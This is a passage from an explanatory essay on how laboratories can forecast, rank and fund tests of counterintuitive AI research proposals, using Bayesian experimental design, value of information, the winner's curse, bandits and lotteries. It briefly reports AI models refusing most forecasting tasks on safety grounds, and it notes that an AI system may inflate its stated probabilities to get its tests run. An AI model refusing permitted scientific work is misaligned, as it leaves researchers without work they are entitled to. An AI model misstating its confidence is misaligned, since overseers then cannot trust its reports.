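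The dog-breed and taxi-fare experiments offer a little direct evidence because, for half of the ideas, the models were told to make the score worse. Bansal and colleagues therefore tested ideas that the proposing model understood and expected to fail. The score improved with 15% of these ideas from Fable 5.1, 15% from GPT-6 Astra and 27% from Kimi K3. When told to improve the score, Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time, Astra 62% and Kimi K3 52%. By the chemist's arithmetic, an expectation of failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.17 if it comes from Fable 5.1, 0.28 from Astra and 0.57 from Kimi K3. A lower ratio means stronger evidence that the idea will fail, so the same prediction is over three times as strong from Fable 5.1 as from Kimi K3.

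One of these accidental successes concerned dog breeds. Astra proposed making a penalty on large weights ten times stronger in the first stage of training, and predicted that this would lower the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a drop, of 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1.00σ.

The 15% figure is not a sound base rate for counterintuitive proposals in general. These proposals were small changes to working programs, and many altered the score so little that the rise or fall could have been due to chance. They also had to look reasonable on paper, whereas someone who says "that will never work" usually thinks the proposal doesn't. Still, the results show that when a competent forecaster predicts failure, the chance of success can be large enough to justify a test that needs few resources.

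Hedged predictions also make long shots easy to miss. An idea with a 2% chance of an enormous gain and a 98% chance of a small loss may have a predicted score slightly below the current one, which will put it near the bottom of a ranking by predicted score. A laboratory that wants such ideas should ask the forecaster for the probability of a large gain as well as the expected score.

### Knowing which results nobody can predict

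Results are even harder to predict for opaque proposals. Kahneman and Klein list what a formula needs before it can replace human judgement, including a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. An opaque proposal usually has no similar cases. But Kahneman and Klein also point out that good experts can often recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, even though their confidence in a particular answer is unreliable. That ability may be more useful for triage than their forecasts.

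*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested experts and 15 AI models on 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all published after March 2025. Experts answered about 20% correctly, and the models scored between 14% and 26%. Both also rated how predictable each result was without doing the experiment. Experts answered only about 5% of questions correctly when they thought the result was unpredictable, but about 80% when they thought it was highly predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20% regardless of how they rated predictability or their own confidence.

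So an expert who says "I can't tell without running it" is usually reliable, and one who says the result is obvious is worth listening to. But the experts averaged 20%, so they can't have found many of the results predictable. The questions also came from experiments that other scientists had chosen to run and publish, and a system like Urania may propose stranger experiments than any of those.

That test included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Much stronger models have since replaced them and may judge their own limits better. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) is a newer collection of experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine that hides each outcome until the forecaster has committed to a prediction. In its first comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 ended most of their runs by refusing on safety grounds, mainly in chemistry, biology and medicine, so only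 28 tasks had scores from all thirteen set-ups.

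## Choosing a test by what it is expected to teach

Running an experiment teaches people little if they can already predict the result. Bayesian experimental design is a way to estimate in advance how much each possible experiment is likely to change what we believe, so that the one with the largest expected change can be run first. A laboratory could use it to rank hundreds of AI proposals. But the calculation starts from somebody's prior beliefs, and when a proposal is counterintuitive, the experts' prior beliefs are in dispute.

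### Uncertainty in bits

The British statistician Dennis Lindley introduced the method's central measure in a 1956 paper, *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. He borrowed entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. For a hypothesis with probability p, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is zero when we are certain, 0.29 bits when the probability is 5% or 95%, and 1 bit, its maximum, at 50%. Expected information gain is the entropy before an experiment minus the average entropy after it. If θ is the hypothesis, x the experiment and y a possible result, then

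$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(\theta) - \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,H(\theta \mid y, x)$$

The same quantity has a second form. Our total uncertainty about the hypothesis and the result together doesn't depend on which of them we learn first, so H(θ) + H(Y | θ) = H(Y) + H(θ | Y), where Y is the unknown result. Rearranging gives

$$H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid \theta)$$

The left side is the expected information gain, and both sides equal the mutual information between hypothesis and result. The right side is often easier to think about. An experiment is informative if we can't predict its result now but could if we knew whether the hypothesis was true. We can't predict a coin toss, but knowing whether a drug works wouldn't help us predict it, so the toss teaches us nothing about the drug.

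### One test at four priors

Take again a cheap test that is positive for 80% of the ideas that work and 5% of those that don't. Its expected information gain depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior | Chance of a positive result | Probability after a positive | Probability after a negative | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.5% | 94% | 17% | 0.48 bits |
| 5% | 8.75% | 46% | 1.1% | 0.12 bits |
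| 1% | 5.75% | 14% | 0.2% | 0.027 bits |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.6% | 0.02% | 0.003 bits |

For the 5% row, the entropy starts at 0.286 bits. It would be 0.995 bits after a positive result and 0.087 after a negative one. The average, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.0875 × 0.995 + 0.9125 × 0.087 = 0.167 bits, so the gain is 0.12 bits.

The test and its cost are the same in every row, but a panel that ranked by information gain would value the test four times as highly for the 50% idea as for the 5% idea. At low priors, the gain is roughly proportional to the prior, so a laboratory that uses its experts' priors will put counterintuitive proposals near the bottom, much as if it had ranked them by plausibility. Ideas the experts consider nearly certain also rank low (the gain is 0.09 bits at a prior of 95%).

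The 5% row also has an odd feature. A positive result, the one the proposer hopes for, raises the entropy from 0.286 to 0.995 bits, so by this measure the laboratory has lost information. It has plainly learned something, though: an idea it had nearly written off is now close to an even bet. For a single result, it can make more sense to measure how far the belief has moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new belief from the old one:

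$$D = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid y)\,\log_2\frac{p(\theta \mid y)}{p(\theta)}$$

This comes to 1.02 bits for the positive result and 0.03 for the negative one. The average, weighted by the probability of each result, is again 0.12 bits. The two measures always have the same average, but they can differ greatly for a particular result.

### Why the calculation is expensive

The expected gain from a yes-or-no test takes a few lines of arithmetic to calculate, but most experiments produce a curve, an image or a long list of numbers. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) explains why the gain is harder to estimate for these. A computer draws a hypothesis from the prior, simulates a result, and compares how probable that result is under that hypothesis with how probable it is on average over all hypotheses. That average is unknown, so every simulated result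 needs a second round of simulations. With 10,000 results and 100 hypotheses for each, a single design takes a million evaluations, and there may be thousands of designs to compare. Making the error ten times smaller takes about 1,000 times as much computing, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average.

Newer methods need less computation. One trains a model once to approximate the average probability of any result, so the computation for the two rounds adds instead of multiplying. Another, deep adaptive design, trains a neural network before the experiment starts. The network can then select each next step almost instantly from the results so far.

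All of these methods need a simulator that gives the probability of each result if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. A laboratory can often build one from earlier experiments if the proposal is conventional, but if the proposal is opaque, it may have no idea what results to expect in either case, and then a faster algorithm doesn't help.

### Letting a language model supply the probabilities

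Language models can put a probability on almost anything, so researchers have tried using them in place of a simulator. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the game 20 Questions, in which one model has to identify an animal, celebrity or thing by asking another model questions. At each turn, the questioner lists possible targets, discards those that conflict with earlier answers, writes candidate questions, and asks the one with the highest expected information gain. This raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with prompting the model for a good question. For GPT-4o with celebrities as targets, the success rate rose from 45% to 86%.

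In one variation, GPT-4o, now an old model, chose the question with the least predictable answer and identified only 64% of the celebrities. Choosing this way favors questions like whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal. The answer is hard to predict even if you know who the person is, so hearing it barely narrows the list. Scientists can make the same mistake. A result may be hard to predict because it bears on an open question or because the instrument is noisy, and only the first is a reason to run the experiment.

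When the model chose the most informative question by its own judgement, from candidates produced in the same way, the result was 50%. Much of the improvement came from the explicit calculation.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, found something similar in biology. Most of them work at Edison Scientific, the company behind Kosmos. In each task, a model gets a hypothesis (for example, that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells) and 16 related experiments with hidden results, and it chooses which result to see first. Random choices gained 0.023 bits on average, and the best prompted model gained 0.062. Explicit calculation with Ibis0, a model they had trained to give calibrated probabilities, gained 0.155 bits. When they simply asked Ibis0 to choose, it did no better than models without this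 training, so calibration helped only when combined with the calculation.

The advantage was smaller when measured by the number of experiments needed to reach a given level of belief in the right answer. Ibis0 with the calculation needed 30 to 40% fewer than random choice, but it only slightly outperformed Claude Opus 5, prompted in the ordinary way. The team also used a version of Ibis0 itself to measure the gains in bits. The team built the tasks so that exactly half of the hypotheses were true, which is close to the proportion at which an experiment can teach the most. The study therefore doesn't show how well the method would choose among hypotheses that are unlikely to be true.

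The models' probabilities were poor before training. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could rank true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, but their stated probabilities scored no better than answering 50% every time. Every model also overreacted to evidence on average. The worst was an open model that answered without reasoning first, and its changes in belief were about eight times too large. A laboratory that takes both its prior and its updates from a model without this training could therefore get the wrong information gains even if it does the calculation correctly.

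### What the result is worth to someone who has to act

Lindley designed his measure for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". A funder usually does have a decision to make, and for that the relevant quantity is the value of information: how much better the decision is likely to be with the result than without it. If a is an action and U its payoff, then

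$$\text{VOI} = \sum_y p(y)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid y] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

The first term is the expected payoff if we see the result and then choose the best action, and the second is the expected payoff if we choose now.

Suppose the cheap test comes before a full project costing $1 million. A conventional idea has a 50% chance of working and would be worth $3 million if it did. Without the test, the laboratory should go ahead, with an expected profit of $500,000. With the test, it goes ahead only after a positive result, and its expected profit is 0.425 × (0.941 × $3 million − $1 million) = $775,000. The test is worth the difference, $275,000.

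A counterintuitive idea has a 5% chance of working and would be worth $15 million if it did. Without the test, pursuing the idea would lose $250,000 on average, so the laboratory should drop it and gain nothing. With the test, the laboratory's expected gain is 0.0875 × (0.457 × 15 − 1) = 0.51 million dollars, so the test is worth about $510,000. That is nearly twice what the test is worth for the conventional idea, although it yields only a quarter as many bits.

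Changing the payoffs can make either test worthless. If the conventional idea were worth $10 million, the laboratory should run the project even after a negative result, because a 17% chance of $10 million is worth more than the project costs. The test would still provide 0.48 bits of information, but its result wouldn't change the decision. If the counterintuitive idea were worth only $2 million, even a positive result wouldn't justify the project.

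Value of information reverses the ranking only if the payoff is real, and proposers can inflate payoffs. The value also still depends on the prior. If the chance of success is 1% instead of 5%, the test of the $15 million idea is worth about $60,000, and at 0.1% it is worth nothing. Information gain doesn't require estimating payoffs, which makes it attractive in basic research, where nobody can list the decisions a result might affect. But Ginebra (2007) notes in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* that statisticians have no universal agreement on what a valid measure of information is, and that the usual criteria ignore the cost of the experiment, so a laboratory with a limited budget has to account for cost separately.

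### Hypotheses with no chance of being believed

If a hypothesis has a prior probability of exactly zero, no result can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies every likelihood ratio by zero. The expected information gain of any test of the hypothesis is therefore also zero. An expert who calls a proposal impossible, and means it literally, has permanently removed it from the calculation. Statisticians' standard advice, known as Cromwell's rule, is to reserve zero probability for logical contradictions. The rule is named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken.

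Leaving a hypothesis out of the model has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, and is much harder to notice. Someone who never thought of bacteria as a possible cause of ulcers would not have written down a probability for it. Language models don't reliably fill such gaps. Choudhury and colleagues found that the models were heavily overconfident about a few possibilities, even with careful prompting. Their remedy was to ask for varied batches of hypotheses, give every surviving one the same weight, and generate new ones as answers came in.

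Another remedy is a catch-all hypothesis, which stands for "something we haven't thought of". Suppose three known explanations have a 32% chance each and the catch-all has 4%. The experiment then produces a result to which each known explanation had given a probability of 1%. If the catch-all spreads its probability evenly over ten possible results, it had given this one 10%. Its probability rises to

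$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.10}{0.04 \times 0.10 + 0.96 \times 0.01} = 0.29$$

A rise from 4% to 29% would be a good reason for the laboratory to look for a new explanation before running more tests of the old ones. The 10% is hard to justify, though, because nobody knows what an unspecified hypothesis predicts. A catch-all is therefore more useful for warning that the right explanation may be missing from the list than for choosing experiments.

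### When the model of the experiment is wrong

The calculation can also go wrong when every hypothesis is on the list but the model of how results arise is mistaken. Rainforth and colleagues note that if a scientist assumes a relationship is a straight line, the calculation always rates measurements at the two ends of the range as the most informative, whatever the prior. A pharmacologist who assumed this about a drug would test only the lowest and highest doses. If the drug works best at a middle dose, she might see no effect at either end and conclude that it does nothing, and the method would keep selecting the same two doses. A wrong model does more harm here than in ordinary statistics because it affects which data are collected as well as how they are analysed.

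Laboratories are particularly likely to misjudge a test's error rates when a proposal is strange, because such proposals often need a new kind of test whose error rates nobody has measured. Suppose a laboratory assumes that false positives occur 5% of the time, but the real rate is 30%. For an idea with a 5% prior, it expects to gain 0.12 bits, but the test would provide only 0.036 bits even if the laboratory knew the real rate. After a positive result, the laboratory believes that the idea has a 46% chance of working, when the correct figure is 12%.

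The obvious precaution is to try the test first on cases with known answers. A method that plans only one step ahead would never choose this check, because the check teaches nothing about the new idea. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that the best sequence of experiments sometimes begins with one of little immediate value.

Statisticians have also tried to make the calculation itself more cautious. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) scores each experiment by how much it would be expected to teach under the least helpful model within a set distance of the scientist's own, then chooses the experiment with the highest score. Without the limit on distance, the worst case could always be a model in which the result has nothing to do with the hypothesis. The method in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian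 Inference* (2025) performs about as well as the standard one when the scientist's model is right and tends to do better when it is wrong. Both methods can protect against moderate errors in a model, but somebody still has to supply one that is roughly right.

### Testing where the expert and the AI disagree

Suppose experts give a proposal a 5% chance and the AI system that made it gives it 50%. The cheap test would be expected to provide 0.12 bits of information under the experts' prior and 0.48 under the AI's. The proposal's rank would therefore depend heavily on which prior is used, and neither is neutral.

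The simplest compromise is to average the experts' probability and the AI's. With equal weights, the prior is 27.5% and the test's expected information gain is 0.41 bits. The weights should reflect how well each source has predicted similar results, so equal weights are hard to defend if the AI system has no record. A system will also state high probabilities if it learns that doing so gets its tests run. If the proposal is opaque, careful experts may decline to give a probability, and the average would then be just the AI's number.

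Averaging the expert's and the AI's priors also hides their disagreement, which is useful information. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) splits expected information gain into information about which family of models is correct and information about the details within that family. If we treat the expert and the AI as two such families, about 0.30 of the 0.41 bits concern whether the proposal works, given either prior, and the remaining 0.115 concern whose prior is better.

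The experts expect a positive result 8.75% of the time and the AI system expects one 42.5% of the time, so a positive result favours the AI by 4.9 to 1. A laboratory that began with equal trust in both would give the AI's prior an 83% chance of being the better one after a positive result, and a 39% chance after a negative one. If the experts had given the hypothesis a 40% chance of being true instead of 5%, the test would have provided only 0.004 bits of information about whom to trust, because both sides would have expected a positive result with nearly the same probability.

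One result is still weak evidence. About one in twenty proposals that experts rate at 5% should succeed, so a single success doesn't show that the 5% was a mistake. Over ten independent proposals with the same two priors, four positive results would favour the AI by about 35 to 1, and one positive would favour the experts by about 13 to 1. The laboratory can also apply what it learns to later proposals, a benefit not included in the information gain or payoff of a single proposal. Before the test, both sides need to write down their probabilities and agree on the test's error rates, so that the side that turns out to be wrong can't blame the test.

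An AI system, or a scientist who supports its proposal, may also look for the experiment that would persuade the doubters. Rainforth and colleagues cite a 1993 paper by Etzioni and Kadane on designing an experiment for another person's analysis. In the example, a positive result is fairly likely by the AI system's estimate, so the test should raise the experts' probability from 5% to 20% on average. By the experts' own estimate, their probability should stay at 5% on average. Both estimates can follow from correct reasoning, and the proposer has more reason to pay for the test.

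### AutoDiscovery's search for surprises

AutoDiscovery, a system from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), uses a related quantity to decide what to investigate without a question from a scientist. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, gave it datasets and let it propose hypotheses, write programs to test them on the data, and follow up on the most surprising results. A test takes about 75 seconds on average, so the system can run it and measure how far the result moved the model's belief. This measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the worked example, which the paper calls Bayesian surprise. Averaged over the possible results, it equals the expected information gain.

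To measure belief, the system asks GPT-4o 30 times whether a hypothesis is true, before it has seen the result, and counts the yes answers. It then shows the model the result and asks 30 more times. If k answers are yes the first time and m the second, the two beliefs are the beta distributions

$$\text{Beta}(1+k,\; 31-k) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Beta}(1+k+m,\; 61-k-m)$$

For example, with 6 yes answers before and 27 after, the average belief rises from 22% to 55%. A result counts as surprising only if the average reaches or crosses 50%.

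Under this rule, an upward crossing requires at least 30 yes answers across both rounds (k + m ≥ 30), because the second distribution still includes the first 30 answers. A model that was undecided at first, with 14 yes answers, needs only 16 afterwards, but one that rejected the hypothesis all 30 times must then accept it all 30 times. The measure therefore registers an upward surprise most easily when the model was unsure, and least easily when it was certain the hypothesis was false. The search gives every surprise the same reward of 1, however large the shift.

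The system uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method long used in game-playing programs. It builds a tree in which each new hypothesis branches off from earlier ones. At each step, it uses a score to choose a branch. The score adds the share of surprises found there so far to a bonus for branches the system has rarely visited. The system then proposes a new hypothesis based on that branch, tests it, and updates the scores back to the root. The bonus keeps it from spending the whole budget on the first branch that produces a surprise.

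The team ran this on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29% more surprises than other search methods, and did best on 17 of the 21 datasets. The surprises were more often hypotheses the model had believed and the data failed to support than ones it had doubted and the data supported. The first kind is useful for correcting a model's beliefs, but it doesn't identify apparently hopeless ideas that work.

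The team then asked three people to judge each of more than 500 findings. Measuring a change of belief worked much better than asking the model for its opinion. About 67% of AutoDiscovery's surprising findings also surprised the human judges (95% confidence interval 63 to 71%). When the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the model, if asked directly, called surprising, interesting or useful, the figures were 11%, 15% and 21% respectively.

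The judges had a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical subject and were recruited through Prolific, a site for finding survey participants, though the paper calls them domain experts. They typically spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses. Among those most familiar with the dataset and its field, the figure was 62%. A finding that surprises a well-educated engineer can be common knowledge among the economists who collected the data.

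### What a surprising finding can turn out to be

Some surprises only repeat earlier ones. AutoDiscovery compared each result with what GPT-4o believed at the outset and ignored what the search had found since, so ten variations on one discovery could count as ten surprises. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, gave the model its most relevant earlier findings before asking for its prior belief, which reduced the total number of surprises by about 37%. Experts in neuroscience and social science agreed that earlier findings already pointed to 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in one field and 8 of 32 in the other. Changing the reward to account for earlier findings did not affect how many new surprises the search found. That number rose, by 31% on average, only when the system also filtered out hypotheses that earlier results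 could predict and favoured those least like anything it had tried.

Searching for surprise also did little to pick out important findings. In the original study, people gave findings from the surprise-driven search an average usefulness rating of 0.79 out of 1, and findings from the three other rewards averaged between 0.78 and 0.80. *StatefulDiscovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) used an AI judge to compare AutoDiscovery with a plain agent that had the same underlying model. The judge rated 36 of AutoDiscovery's 387 claims (9.3%) as both well supported and valuable, compared with 47 of the plain agent's 381 (12.3%). Chen, Liu and Yang were promoting a rival system and allowed only 40 program runs per task, far fewer than AutoDiscovery normally uses, but their result gives no sign that searching for surprise produced better claims.

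A result can also look surprising because the model knows little or reasons badly. The biology experiments that exposed overreaction in language models suggest that some large shifts in belief come from the model rather than the strength of the evidence. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes how student teams at the University of Washington used AutoDiscovery. One team gave it 24,000 simulated nuclear-reactor configurations. About half of the hypotheses it produced were illogical, and none were worth pursuing. The team thought this happened because the system compares results with expectations about the real world, so artificial numbers looked surprising for no good reason. When given real reactor measurements, the system produced about 15 leads that seemed worth a closer look.

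Even a hypothesis that fits the data may be false about the world. In *Searching for What Matters* (2026), researchers built artificial datasets from hidden causal rules, so they could change one variable and see its true effect on the outcome. The best system's hypotheses held up 47% of the time, under a strict standard that normally also required the size of the effect to be right to within 10%. Researchers can't check a real dataset against known rules, so the only way to find out is to intervene. For example, one of the student teams got a lead from AutoDiscovery that the routine tests engineers use to check a lithium battery's health may themselves wear the battery out. The evidence was a correlation, so confirming it would take a controlled experiment.

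## Dividing a limited budget among many proposals

A laboratory following up AutoDiscovery's battery lead would have to pay for the controlled experiment from the same budget as its other tests. A laboratory with hundreds of proposals and money for a few dozen tests usually estimates what each proposal is worth, ranks them, and funds from the top. This procedure has a predictable flaw, which is worse when experts cannot judge the proposals.

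### Why the best of a hundred estimates disappoints

The winner's curse got its name from auctions. When oil companies bid for drilling rights, each estimates how much oil is in the ground, and the winner is often the company that overestimated the most. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million, according to a review cited in *Decision System Engineering* (2026). In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

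Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that the same thing happens without an auction. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to do worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average, because the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 proposals whose true values average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and it estimates each value with an error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the highest estimate is about 3.5. But only half of the variance in the estimates comes from real differences between proposals, so the top-ranked proposal's expected true value is about 1.8.

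In general, if m is the average true value, σ the standard deviation of true values and τ that of the errors, a proposal with estimate x has an expected true value of

$$m + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,(x-m)$$

Statisticians call this correction shrinkage, because it pulls every estimate toward the average. With errors of 3 instead of 1, the fraction is 1/10. The best of 100 estimates would be about 7.9, and the laboratory should expect a true value of only about 0.79.

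If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that in decisions generally, the choice may be fine even though its estimated value is too high. A laboratory still needs the corrected value to decide whether even its top proposal is worth the cost of a test.

The disappointment is larger when the options are close in true value. For three options, it averages 0.85 times the standard deviation of the errors if they are equally good, and 0.54 times if their true values are one standard deviation apart. Both figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which corrected a simulation error that had put the second at 0.22.

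The winner's curse affects AI systems that improve themselves. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions in the set, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 new questions, and with 256 the gap was 1 to 5 points. In one experiment where the starting instructions were already good, the 16-question runs showed average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0.

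Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. However, fresh data correct only for luck. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) points out that if the model behind an estimate is biased, the bias remains. For example, a detector design that exploits a gap in a simulator will score just as well when someone runs the simulator again.

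### Noisy estimates crowd the top of a ranking

Suppose a laboratory has 100 conventional proposals, whose value it estimates with errors of 1, and 100 opaque ones, whose value it estimates with errors of 3. True values have the same distribution in both groups. If the laboratory ranks all 200 by raw estimate and funds the top ten, an average of 9.8 of them will be opaque. The ten funded proposals will have an average estimate of about 5.5 but an average true value of about 0.6. Funding the ten conventional proposals with the highest estimates would have given an average true value of about 1.2.

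Shrinkage fixes this, but opaque proposals then rarely get funded. When the laboratory multiplies the conventional estimates by 1/2 and the opaque ones by 1/10, an opaque proposal reaches the top ten only about once in five rounds. If experts had no information about opaque proposals, all of them would get the average value and none would be funded.

That would be the right decision if the laboratory knew that the true values of opaque proposals had a standard deviation of 1, but it only assumed this. If the real figure were 3, the correct fraction would be 1/2, and the best-looking of the 100 opaque proposals would be worth about 5.3 on average, three times as much as the best-looking conventional one. A laboratory that never tests an opaque proposal can't find out which figure is right. Companies with thousands of past trials are better placed to estimate it, and *Breaking the Winner's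 Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports that a shrinkage method reduced bias in experiments at Meta.

### Testing everything a little

One remedy is to spend a little on many proposals before spending a lot on a few. Machine-learning researchers do this with a procedure called successive halving, which, despite its name, often keeps a third of the candidates at each step. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a version with 81 candidates:

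1. Give each of the 81 one unit of testing and keep the best 27.
2. Give each of the 27 three units and keep the best 9.
3. Give each of the 9 nine units and keep the best 3.
4. Give each of the 3 twenty-seven units and keep the best one.

Each round uses 81 units, for a total of 324. Giving all 81 candidates the longest test would take 2,187.

Successive halving eliminates any idea that is slow to show results in the first round. A drug that helps only after months of treatment would fail a two-day pilot. Hyperband, an extension of the method, reduces this risk by running the procedure several times, with first tests ranging from short ones on many candidates to long ones on a few. Laboratory stages also differ in cost, and *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) adapts successive halving to account for this.

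### Rules that reward uncertainty

A second remedy comes from bandit theory, named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts must divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might be better. Some bandit rules add a bonus for rarely tried options, as AutoDiscovery's search does. Another rule, Thompson sampling, draws a random success rate for each option from the gambler's current beliefs about it, then tries the option with the highest draw.

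For a laboratory, the options should be sources of proposals, since it normally tests a given proposal once. Suppose its conventional source has a record equivalent to 12 successes and 88 failures, or Beta(12, 88), and it starts a new AI system at Beta(1, 19). The new system has an expected success rate of 5% against 12%, but that estimate is so uncertain that Thompson sampling gives it about 11% of the tests. If its first 30 tests all fail, its share drops to 0.6%. If three of them succeed, its share rises to 20%, though its expected rate is still only 8%. (This version counts successes. A laboratory that expects some successes to be worth much more than others should draw payoffs instead.)

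Machines have chosen their own next experiments this way for years. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Eve, a robot that used the results of each round of drug screening to select the next. A newer question is how the choice should change as the money runs out, because a discovery about what works is less useful with little budget left to act on it. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeScientist*, built a rule for this into a system that plans and runs machine-learning research. It picks a line of research with probability proportional to

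$$Q^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \min\left(\frac{1}{\text{share of budget left}},\, 10\right)$$

where Q is the average result of that line so far. Take two lines with results of 0.6 and 0.4. At the start, the better one gets 60% of the attempts. With half the budget left it gets 69%, and with a tenth left, 98%. Across 12 research tasks, PrimeScientist scored 10.3% higher on average than a system that kept refining a single line, with about half as many attempts on the same budget. It also did better than versions that chose at random, chose greedily, or used a standard bandit rule.

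Bandit rules work best when results arrive quickly. If a trial takes five years, the laboratory has to commit most of its money before it learns anything. Bandit rules also work less well when there are too many options: *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) cites earlier work on the added burden of exploring when the options are unlimited. In either case, it is simpler to set aside a fixed share of the budget for opaque proposals and choose among them by lottery. Nobody can rank these proposals well, so ranking them would mostly reward lucky errors and persuasive writing.

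### Two hundred proposals and $720,000

Suppose a laboratory has 100 conventional proposals and 100 opaque ones. A pilot costs $2,000 and is positive for 80% of the ideas that work and 10% of those that don't. A full test costs $20,000, and the corresponding rates are 90% and 5%, respectively. Ten percent of the conventional proposals and 4% of the opaque ones work, but the laboratory doesn't know the second figure. It reserves a quarter of its money, $180,000, for opaque proposals.

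The other $540,000 pays for pilots of all 100 conventional proposals and full tests of the 17 that pass. The reserve is too small for 100 opaque pilots, so the laboratory draws 50 proposals by lot. About six pass, and it draws four of those for full tests. On average, this gives:

| | Conventional | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 100 | 50 |
| Pass the pilot and work | 8 | 1.6 |
| Pass the pilot but don't work | 9 | 4.8 |
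| Full tests | 17 | 4 |
| Pass the full test and work | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| Pass the full test but don't work | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The laboratory ends with about 8.7 positive results, of which 0.6 are false. If it had stopped after the pilots and believed them, 14 of its 23 positive results would have been false. If it had skipped the pilots and spent its whole budget on full tests of 36 randomly chosen conventional proposals, it would have found only about three ideas that work, along with one or two false positives.

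The more tests a laboratory runs, the more false positives it should expect. If none of the 200 proposals worked, about 14 would still reach a full test, and there would be a 51% chance that at least one passed. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) calculates that a researcher who runs 60 tests at the usual 5% threshold should expect three false positives.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false results among those a laboratory announces. It uses p-values, which measure how often chance alone would produce a result at least as strong. To keep the false share at 10% over 60 tests, the laboratory lists the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1/60 of 10%, the second with 2/60 of 10%, and so on. It then accepts every result up to and including the last one whose p-value is below its limit.

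These calculations assume that errors in the two stages are independent. A contaminated reagent that causes a false result in the pilot will cause one in the full test too if both use it, so the second stage should use different materials and, if possible, a different method of measurement.

### Evidence that random choices can teach more

The best-known evidence for choosing experiments at random comes from chemistry. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (*Nature*, 2019), Jia, Lynch and colleagues studied recipes for growing metal oxide crystals with amines, a family of nitrogen compounds. Chemists habitually favored certain amines, and 17% of the amines appeared in 79% of the reported crystals. The team then ran 548 experiments with randomly chosen ingredients and conditions. Neither the popularity of an amine nor that of the conditions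 correlated with whether the reaction succeeded. Models trained on a small set of random reactions also predicted results better than models trained on a larger set that people had chosen.

In this field, the experts' habits had added little and had left much of the range unexplored. But the study doesn't justify choosing clinical trials at random, because it tested quick, inexpensive reactions within limits that chemists had set, and success meant only that a crystal formed.

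Some research funders have tried partial lotteries. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, choosing among applications that a panel considers workable and potentially transformative. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of applicants in which 63% supported the lottery for these grants and 25% opposed it. For other types of grant, 40% were in favor and 37% against. Support was higher among applicants who had won.

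That survey measured whether applicants accept a lottery, which is weak evidence of whether a lottery funds better research. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany tried a design that allows some comparison between projects chosen by a jury and projects chosen by lot. From 2017, a jury for its "Experiment!" programme picked some projects, and the foundation drew others by lot from the remaining applications that the jury considered good enough. Because the jury chose first, a difference in later success between the two groups could reflect its judgement or the extra confidence of the people it chose. The difference could also be due to chance, since the sample was small.

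### Waste, accountability and too many tickets

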